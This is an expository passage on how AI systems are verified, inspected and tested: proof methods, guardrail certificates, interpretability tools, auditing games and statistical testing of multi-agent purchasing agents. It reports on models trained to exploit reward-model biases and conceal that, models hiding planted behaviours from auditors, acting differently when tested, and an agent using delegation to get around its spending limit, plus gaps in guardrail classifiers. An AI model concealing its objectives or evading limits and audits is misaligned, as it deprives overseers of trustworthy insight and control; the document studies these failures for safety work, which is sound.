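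They applied this and related methods to 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written directly from a description of the task. They proved that 12 of the networks were exact on every input in a stated domain. For a card-number checksum, the domain contained all 10^16 strings of 16 digits, which they covered by tracking 145 internal states instead of trying each string. One network, which computed the day of the week, was at first wrong by a day on every date because of an incorrect constant.

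These proofs leave almost nothing unproven, but only because every task had an exact specification. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues say, an ordinary program is a simpler way to implement a stand-alone rule of this kind. Developers mostly use learned models for tasks where no one can write such a rule.

### Why language models are harder

The language models behind AI agents are transformers, which use an operation called attention. For each token (a word or part of a word), attention takes a weighted average of values from the tokens so far. If there are two tokens with scores s1 and s2, the first has weight e^s1/(e^s1 + e^s2) and the second has the rest.

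If both scores can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. The two weights always add up to 1, but interval bounds ignore this and allow any total from 0.24 to 1.76. If both tokens carry the value 1, the next layer therefore receives that whole range, even though the true output is exactly 1. Line-based bounds lose less information, but they still have to approximate exponentials, divisions and products of quantities that all depend on the same input. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that such errors accumulate with depth until the bounds are too loose to be useful. The competition's benchmark for image transformers reflects this, as its two models have only two and three layers and its proposers replaced the usual normalisation step.

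Even with perfect bounds, it would be hard to choose which set of inputs to verify for text, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. With images, it makes sense to verify a model on all slightly altered versions of a picture, since a small change in the brightness of every pixel leaves it looking the same. But changing "400" to "4,000" in an order is a tiny edit that greatly changes its meaning, and a polite rewording may keep the meaning even if every word is different.

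A verifier also cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all in the worst case.

One workaround is to verify a small network that takes a language model's output as its input. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers collect several rewordings of a sentence and find the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier must then show that a network with about 4,000 parameters assigns every point in the box to the right class. A proof covers only the small network and that box, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

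### What researchers prove about language models instead

#### Bounds on the probability of a bad response

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce many responses, some of which may be unacceptable. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response is acceptable. A fixed program, which the paper calls an oracle, decides whether each complete response counts as acceptable.

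Suppose a purchasing agent is asked whether it will approve an order above its limit. The model gives probability 0.70 to a complete refusal, which is acceptable, 0.05 to a complete approval, which is not, and 0.25 to unfinished responses. The probability of an acceptable answer is then at least 0.70, if all the unfinished responses prove unacceptable, and at most 0.95, if they all prove acceptable. BEAVER next extends the most probable unfinished response. If the 0.25 then divides into 0.20 acceptable, 0.02 unacceptable and 0.03 still unfinished, the bounds tighten to 0.90 and 0.93. The bounds are valid at every step, so the user can stop at any time.

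Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the largest about 500 times the size of VGG16. The method can handle models this large because it needs only their output probabilities and does not have to bound their internal calculations. It took about two minutes per prompt on tests of toxic language and insecure code. Compared with a method that drew random responses within the same budget, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity test but only 1.2 times as many on the insecure code test.

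In these results, a prompt counts as "safe" if at least 90% of the probability falls on acceptable responses, so a safe prompt may still produce a bad response up to one time in ten. For insecure code, the method left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. So far, it has been better at proving that models are risky than that they are safe.

Each certificate applies to one set of weights, one prompt and one oracle. It covers responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens and assumes the model's probabilities are unaltered. A purchasing agent sees a new prompt with every order and usually writes much more than 32 tokens. The oracle can also be wrong. For toxicity, it was a learned classifier, so the proof is about which responses that classifier accepts.

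Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of requests combined with manipulative instructions. They counted a privacy prompt as risky if it made the model reveal an email address from a leaked set more than 10% of the time. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection's privacy prompts were risky for each of the five models. The result for each prompt is a proof, but the estimate for the whole collection is statistical and applies only to that collection.

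They also examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

#### Certificates for guardrail classifiers

Many developers place a guardrail classifier in front of a language model to block harmful requests. Such a classifier is often a transformer with a final step added. The transformer turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and the final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Kezins and colleagues verify only the final step. They run known toxic prompts through the transformer, draw a box around the resulting points and calculate the lowest total anywhere in the box. This is easy because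 they can set each number separately to whichever end of its range lowers the total. If even the lowest total is high enough, the classifier flags every point in the box.

Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 toxic prompts. In every case, the box around the prompts' points contained points that the classifier would not flag. They call these safety holes, but the finding is weaker than that name suggests, because a hole may not correspond to any prompt. Suppose four toxic prompts produce the points (0, 2), (4, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and the classifier flags any point whose coordinates add up to more than 1.5. It flags all four prompts, but the box around them has a corner at (0, 1), which it would not flag. The researchers cannot tell whether any prompt produces such a point, because they cannot convert it back into text.

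A successful certificate would also be limited. For the largest classifier, a box drawn around 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of the toxic prompts that the researchers had held back. The researchers then replaced the box with bell-shaped clusters and calculated the probability that the classifier flags a point drawn from them. At the best-balanced threshold, certified coverage was 90% and 80% for two of the classifiers and 55% for the third. These figures apply only if future toxic prompts follow the fitted clusters, and someone trying to get past the guardrail has a strong incentive to write prompts that don't.

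#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the deployed system so that a proof doesn't have to analyse the network's internal calculations. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that a small change to the original image can't shift this vote very far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a label wins with probability p above one half, the label stays the same whenever the straight-line distance between the original and changed images is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16.

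A similar argument works for text if the system hides words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose it hides each word with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces three words. With probability 0.9³, or 0.729, all three are hidden and the original and altered texts look identical. The attacker can change the probability of any label by at most 0.271. A label with probability above 0.771 on the original text therefore still has a majority after any three words are replaced.

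This certificate covers the vote, not the underlying classifier, so the firm must run the vote for every input. It covers replacing up to three words, but not rewording the whole message. Because the system estimates p from a limited number of copies, the result holds only with a stated level of confidence. The method also reduces accuracy, because a classifier that sees a tenth of the words will often misunderstand the message.

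#### Replacing the model with an automaton

Engineers have good methods for verifying automata, which are machines that move between a limited number of states as they read symbols. In a weighted automaton, each move has a number attached, so the machine can represent probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues propose to approximate a transformer by a weighted automaton and verify the automaton. They first rewrite the transformer's attention calculation as a network that reads one token at a time. They then tabulate the network's output for every combination of an input's beginning and ending, up to a chosen length, and derive the automaton's states from patterns in the table.

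The certificate from Agarwal and colleagues covers a transformer with a single attention layer and texts up to a chosen length. It bounds the approximation error, and a property proved for the automaton carries over to the transformer only within that error. The table also grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings and endings it includes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of just two tokens require about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. They have not yet run the method on real transformers, so for now it is a theoretical link between two fields.

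### Guaranteed safe AI

The proofs described so far concern a model's output, but harm occurs when an output has effects in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include those effects in the proof. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
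- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee need not be absolute. It can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

For the three purchasing agents, the world model would describe how orders become charges to the firm, and the specification would limit the firm's total charges to 1,000 a day. A verifier would reject the three caps of 400 because together they allow 1,200.

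Critics object that nobody can write an adequate world model or specification outside narrow fields. If a supplier adds a delivery fee that the model leaves out, the firm can overspend even if the proof is correct. A model would miss far more for an assistant that advises on biology or talks to people in distress, since no equations predict the effects of its words. The specification is just as hard to write. Bollig's remark about defining a dog applies even more to defining harm, and Wadhwa and colleagues concede that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Even when a rule is clear in ordinary language, people can make mistakes translating it into a formal one.

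Supporters reply that a world model can allow a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one, rather than predict exactly what will happen. For instance, it can assume that any charge may exceed the quoted price by up to a fifth. The system can also monitor for events that the model rules out and switch to a simpler, safer mode when one occurs. A written model's assumptions are also easier to criticize than those behind a set of tests, which often stay hidden.

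This reply works well for budgets or power grids, where people know which quantities matter and can measure them. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because limits covering every possible consequence of its advice would probably forbid most useful advice.

In 2024 the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as programme director. The plan was to create languages for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to help produce the models and proofs, and test the results in practical applications. AI would do much of the work that makes formal proof so laborious. The success of vibecheck and the networks in *Spec2Weights* suggests that language models can already do some of this work, but in both cases people had decided beforehand exactly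 what to prove.

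## Inspecting what happens inside a model

Researchers who inspect a model's internal workings can study how it arrives at its answers without first stating a property to check, as a proof requires. They can read every weight and every intermediate number, and change any of them to see what happens, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Suppose the firm tests two models as price checkers. One compares each price with the catalogue. The other approves every order from a familiar supplier and objects to all others. If all the wrong prices in the test come from unfamiliar suppliers, and all the right ones from familiar suppliers, the two models give the same answers. They would differ only if a familiar supplier overcharged or an unfamiliar one charged the right price.

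*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is general. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, but some solve the task in different ways and so behave differently on new inputs. Further tests could distinguish the two checkers, but only if the tester thinks of the right case. Inspection could show which information each checker uses.

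They also explain why a learner might choose a shortcut over the intended rule. In Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to possible weights, the more probable solution after n examples is roughly the one with the lower value of nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose the shortcut's average error is 0.001 higher than the intended rule's, but its λ is lower by 10. The shortcut is then more probable, despite fitting worse, until 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, at about 117,000 examples. Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, so this is at best a guide to what developers should expect.

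### Superposition

A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern across several units. Researchers call this superposition. It makes a network harder to inspect than it would be if each unit stood for one thing.

Two units are enough to show how it works. Suppose they must represent three features of an order, using these patterns:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
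|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Supplier | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect the price, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by the matching values in the price pattern and adds the results. This gives 1 if only the price is present and −0.5 if only the date or only the supplier is. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the layer can distinguish the features when only one is present. If all three occur together, their patterns add up to zero and the layer cannot detect any of them. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

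Neither unit has a role of its own. If an auditor sets unit 1 to zero, the price signal disappears and the other two signals fall by a quarter. The auditor might call unit 1 "the price unit" and overlook its effect on the other two signals.

### Self-repair

Removing larger parts of a network can mislead an auditor too. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. The final total determines the score of each possible next token.

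In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as ones about which sport a certain player plays. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. They also measured it by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

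For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first. It was expected to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Removing one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

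An audit that removes one part at a time is unreliable when other parts can compensate for the missing one. Suppose layer P adds 10 points to the score of an answer, and later layers make up 70% of the loss when it is removed. Layer Q adds 4 points and has no backup. Removing P lowers the score by 3 points and removing Q lowers it by 4, so the auditor ranks Q as more important. Removing P's backup may barely change the score, because the backup contributes little while P is working. The auditor then records both P and its backup as minor, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

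The two price checkers in the purchasing pipeline also back each other up, but the designer included them in the table of failures. Nobody has such a table for a trained network. Checking every pair among 1,000 parts would take 499,500 experiments and would still miss backups that involve three parts. Because a backup may take over, a developer who disables the apparent source of a harmful behaviour cannot assume that the behaviour is gone.

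It is unclear why networks repair themselves. Some researchers had suspected dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

A related effect occurs in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of open models, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer added. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution sometimes made the next layer supply part of it.

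Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". The researchers have not tested this explanation directly, but the cancelling is well documented. A feature found at one layer may therefore have little effect on the answer.

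### Feature dictionaries

Because of superposition, researchers look for patterns across units rather than for meaningful single units. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the values of its units at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of values from a few entries in a much larger dictionary. If c is the recorded set, the result is c = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + e, where each v is a dictionary entry, each β is its strength, and e is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild.
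3. They look at the texts on which an entry is strongest and give it a label, such as "prices". A language model often does the labelling.
4. They strengthen or weaken the entry inside the model to see whether the behaviour changes as the label suggests.

A dictionary can rebuild a layer's values well without explaining how the model uses them, and its labels can be poor. Patrawala and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a language model rated more than half of the active entries as irrelevant, or only vaguely related, to the text at hand. The researchers in that study also had to raise some entries to as much as ten times their highest natural strength to steer the model. Cancellation between layers may partly explain both results, because a dictionary for a single layer cannot separate lasting features from those the next layer will remove.

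### Tracing a circuit

A transcoder is an autoencoder variant that predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so its entries describe a step of the calculation. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads from one layer and can write to several later ones, so it can represent both a feature and its later removal.

Researchers use transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer. They first build a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the parts of the original that process each token separately. For a given prompt, they fix the attention weights at their original values and add back the transcoders' errors, so that both models give the same output. With attention fixed, they can calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. They drop the weak links and draw the rest as a graph. Finally, they change some of these features in the original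 model and check whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

A graph of this kind explains one answer to one prompt, so an auditor can learn little from it about the model's answers to other prompts. The graph does not explain why the model attended to certain words, because the researchers fixed the attention weights. Where the added-back errors contribute much to the answer, the graph shows only that something unexplained happened. The method therefore gives no single figure for the share of a model's behaviour that it explains.

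### Changing a concept inside the model

Causal intervention gives stronger evidence than reading a model's internal states alone, because a model may contain information that it does not use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) combines the two in a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives the pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are strongest at a given layer.

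One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept for another produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Yet the lens patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the values at any layer. To test whether the rest of the variation could also affect the answers, the researchers located the unspoken concepts by a separate method and split each into the part made of lens patterns and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted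 in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens patterns fixed.

These percentages are success rates for interventions on one kind of question, not shares of everything the model does. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Much routine processing evidently does not depend on the lens patterns, and the researchers accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not either. The lens can also only show concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, if at all.

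### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether inspection finds faults that the auditors do not already know about. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find the fault without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They taught a model that the programs scoring its answers during training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered this objective. These teams used feature dictionaries as well as manipulative prompts and searches of the training data, so the result does not show how much inspection contributed.

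Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 strongest words at the start of its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them in a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

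*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring excessively to the user. The models were trained not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent replaces the human teams, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the suspect model, which tests its behaviour rather than inspecting its internals. Models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and more thorough training against disclosure made the audit harder.

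*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps to explain when prompts alone are enough to find a bias in a model. An auditing agent had 15 turns to find a bias planted in a model that answers clinical questions, and using an inspection tool took two of them. Without such tools, the agent did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). Inspection is probably most useful when a model's written reasoning omits the real cause of its answer.

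All of these faults were planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant faults with narrow extra training, and that a tool that helps to find them may not help with faults that arise naturally. Narrow training could leave unusually clear traces, which would make inspection look more effective in the games than it is. A team that finds nothing also hasn't shown that the model is sound, because nobody knows how many real faults it would miss.

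### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers that had learned to output the largest of several numbers. The verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach.

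Suppose a network's input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Without an explanation of how the network works, the verifier can run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives an exact result, but it is the longest possible proof.

Now suppose a researcher finds that the network's attention score rises by 2 from each number to the next, and that the output step copies the number with the most attention. Even if the other three numbers are all the next number down from the largest, the largest receives a weight of e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71. The verifier needs only 64 checks, one for each possible largest number, to see whether a weight of 0.71 guarantees the right output.

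The shorter proof may give a looser bound. If 0.71 is not enough when the largest number is 50, the verifier must count every input with that maximum as a possible failure, including 50, 3, 2, 1, where the weight on 50 is almost exactly 1 and the network may well be right. A longer proof could consider the largest and second-largest numbers together, which takes 2,016 checks when the two differ. It would prove the network right on many of the inputs that the shorter proof counts as possible failures.

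A better explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations produced by any method. Without such a test, people judge explanations largely by whether they seem convincing, but a wrong explanation should lead to a poor bound even if it seems convincing.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found many small errors there with no visible structure. The verifier has to assume the worst about each one, and these assumptions accumulate, much as they do in bound propagation. The networks in the study had a single attention layer and performed a toy task. The researchers suggest that larger networks may require replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour.

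### From one model to several

The experiments described here each examine one model, but their methods could in principle apply to a group. A researcher could read the lens in one purchasing agent while it processes another's message, or swap a concept inside one agent and see whether the other places a different order. The researcher would have to trace the effect through the text the agents send each other, because they share no residual stream. Self-repair could also have a counterpart in groups, if one agent takes over the work of another that the researcher has disabled.

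Even a complete explanation of each purchasing agent would not reveal that their combined caps are too high. Inspection is more useful when an agent in the open group hands an order to another agent. The lens might show whether the first agent treats this as ordinary delegation or as a way around its limit, but the researcher would have to inspect that agent while the whole group is running.

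## Testing the assembled system

A tester can check whether three purchasing agents together keep to their firm's limit of 1,000 by running all three and adding up what they spend. The tester doesn't have to prove anything about the agents, understand how they work internally or know how their behaviour combines. If the total exceeds the limit on a test day, the firm has found the fault, even if nobody had thought to add up the agents' individual spending caps.

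The main argument for testing a whole system is that doing so requires no theory of how the parts combine. The tester needs only a system that runs, as Legay and Delahaye noted in *Statistical Model Checking* (2010). Tests can therefore reveal causes that no analyst listed, such as the overlooked fallback rule in the audit of models reading chemical hazard statements.

Testers have another reason to run the whole system when its agents are built on language models. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent may behave quite differently after several rounds of messages than it did at first, and that tests with single prompts can't cover all the possible message histories.

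### From simulation to deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more potential harm than the one before:

1. Simulation: the agents work on simplified problems in a virtual environment.
2. Sandbox: the agents work under realistic constraints but in isolation. The purchasing agents might see real catalogues, for example, while their orders go nowhere.
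3. Pilot: the agents do real work on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human supervision.
4. Full deployment with monitoring: staff watch for known kinds of failure and have ways of discovering unknown ones, such as reports from users.

If the results of one stage disagree with those of the previous stage, the tester should find out why before going further. The extra supervision in a pilot can hide a fault. An employee who must approve each order might refuse the third agent's order whenever the total nears 1,000, and the firm would start to overspend only after that employee moved to other work.

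A simulation has to include the agents' surroundings, their message system and shared records, and any controls on the agents. Testers can then add agents, cut a communication channel or replace one agent with a faulty one, and watch what changes. The simulation should use exactly the agents the firm will deploy. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent, so earlier results may no longer apply.

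They judge a test by its validity, meaning whether it measures the intended property and supports the decision that people base on it. They distinguish five kinds, which for the purchasing agents lead to these questions:

- Content validity: do the tests cover the relevant cases, including days on which all three agents need expensive stock?
- Criterion validity: do the results predict a known outcome, such as overspending in the pilot?
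- Construct validity: does the measurement capture the right property? The number of messages in which agents agree to save money is a poor measure of whether they do.
- External validity: will the agents behave in the real market as they did in the simulated one?
- Consequential validity: what happens if the firm relies on the test and the test is wrong?

Simulation results are particularly prone to not carrying over to real use. Short runs, few tools and tidy inputs make testing practical, but they leave out conditions that may cause failures later, and a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because a more detailed simulation is harder to calibrate to a particular firm.

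To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the tester has less confidence in the simulation. With a factor of 5, a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. But multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero, so a tester who has seen no failures should multiply the upper bound on the rate instead.

### How many runs a claim needs

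If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 47,000 runs.

Running that many simulations is slow with language models. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), 20 simulations of a population took about 2 seconds when ordinary programs controlled all the agents, and 8,917 seconds when a language model controlled just one of the agents. At that speed, 30,000 simulations would take one machine about 155 days.

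Here n counts runs of the whole system, not messages or agents. If the purchasing agents exchange 50 messages a day, 1,000 test days produce 50,000 messages but only 1,000 daily totals to check against the limit. The messages also aren't independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that each step an agent takes depends on what came before, which violates the independence assumption behind standard bounds.

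Whole runs can also be correlated, for example if they use the same simulated catalogue. The tester then discounts them like correlated estimates from several models, dividing the number of runs by the design effect. This is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in a batch and ρ is the correlation between them. With batches of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 30,000 runs then count as only about 2,750 independent runs, which support a claim of about 1 failure in 900 rather than 1 in 10,000.

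Smaller batches reduce the effective sample size less. If the tester used 3,000 catalogues with 10 runs each, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 30,000 runs would be equivalent to about 15,800 independent runs.

These figures are rough because a tester who has seen no failures can't measure how strongly failures cluster. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), an experiment on groups of language models, avoids assuming a correlation. It repeatedly draws tasks at random from its results, keeping all the runs of each task together, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates as the margin of error. This doesn't work when every run is clean, because every draw then gives a failure rate of zero. A cautious tester can instead count each batch as one trial. With 300 clean batches, the chance that a new batch contains any failure is below about 1%, however strongly the runs within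 a batch are correlated.

### A thousand days of purchasing

Suppose each purchasing agent spends its full 400 on 5% of days and nothing on the rest, independently of the others. Two agents together spend at most 800, so the firm exceeds its limit only when all three spend on the same day. This happens with probability 0.05³, or on about 1 day in 8,000. A test of 1,000 days would miss it with probability (1 − 1/8,000)^1,000, or about 0.88.

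Suppose instead that a shared price signal, such as a supplier's sale, leads all three agents to spend their 400 on the same 2% of days. The tester should expect about 20 breaches in 1,000 days and is almost certain to see at least one. Each agent might still spend its 400 on 5% of days in total, so each agent's records would look the same as before, even though breaches would be 160 times as frequent.

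Testing the whole system therefore works well for the failure that is more likely to matter, as long as the simulated market includes sales, but poorly for the rare coincidence. A single firm might see that coincidence only once in 22 years, but if 10,000 firms used the same three agents, it would happen more than once a day across all of them.

### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

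Engineers of aircraft software reached the limits of testing decades ago. Each critical system on a civil aircraft must cause fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, defend this requirement as sensible because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 0.1 chance of such a failure in 30 years. They doubt that anyone can show that software meets the requirement.

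Their argument starts with an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that the program runs for a further time t without failing is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. For even odds of a further billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of a further billion is about one in a million.

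An observer can be more confident only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence. A good record of the development method is only limited evidence. If all ten previous products of a method proved ultra-reliable, and the observer knew nothing else about the method, the probability that the next product will be ultra-reliable is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with failure-free tests gives more confidence than either alone, but not much more.

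Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by calculating test times. A system that fails with probability 10^−9 on a ten-hour mission runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one expected failure. Removing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. For one program, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

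They also show why engineers can't avoid the problem by combining several moderately reliable programs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two programs fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that failures are independent. Engineers could make the same mistake with the purchasing agents. If a shared signal set off all three on 1 day in 2,000, there would be about a 61% chance that this never happened during a 1,000-day test.

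The argument is strongest for systems that act continuously and must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month meets the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. Many agent systems also have much looser requirements than aircraft. A firm may accept one overspend in 10,000 days, for example.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible by then, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the oracle, which decides whether a run failed. An oracle for purchasing only has to add up charges, but the oracle for harmful advice is often another language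 model. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing that model's verdicts with those of human annotators whenever the system changes. If an oracle misses half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs are evidence for a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

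### Getting more from each run

Researchers have developed several ways to find or estimate rare failures with fewer runs. They all add assumptions to those of plain testing.

#### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, a tester states a property formally, simulates the system and uses a statistical test to decide whether the property holds often enough. The tester need not fix the number of runs in advance. Legay and Delahaye describe a sequential test in which the tester updates a ratio after each run and stops when the ratio is large or small enough.

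Suppose the firm wants to accept a system that fails in 1 run in 10,000 and reject one that fails in 1 in 1,000, with at most about a 5% chance of either mistake. After each run, it updates the ratio of how likely the results are at the worse failure rate to how likely they are at the better one. A clean run lowers this ratio slightly, and a failure multiplies it by 10. The firm can accept the system after about 3,300 clean runs, and it rejects the system if two of the first 1,800 runs fail. Stopping early saves runs when the system is clearly good or bad, but acceptance shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

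Estimating a small rate takes many runs. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the formula ln(2/α)/(2δ²) for the number of runs needed to keep the error within δ with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, an error of at most one percentage point requires about 18,400 runs, and an error of at most 0.01 percentage points requires about 184 million.

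The method also assumes that every uncertain event in the system has a probability. Legay and Delahaye warn that it can't handle choices that have no probability. A supplier's decision to mislead the agents is such a choice, so the tester must either invent a probability for it or test each of the supplier's strategies separately.

#### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the tester alters the purchasing agents so that each spends its full 400 on half of all days. All three now do so on 1 day in 8. Such a day is 1,000 times as likely with the altered agents as with the originals (0.5³/0.05³), so the tester counts each breach as a thousandth of one. A test of 1,000 runs will produce about 125 breaches, giving an estimated rate of 0.125/1,000, or 1 in 8,000. The typical error is about 8%, whereas an ordinary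 test of the same length would probably produce no breaches.

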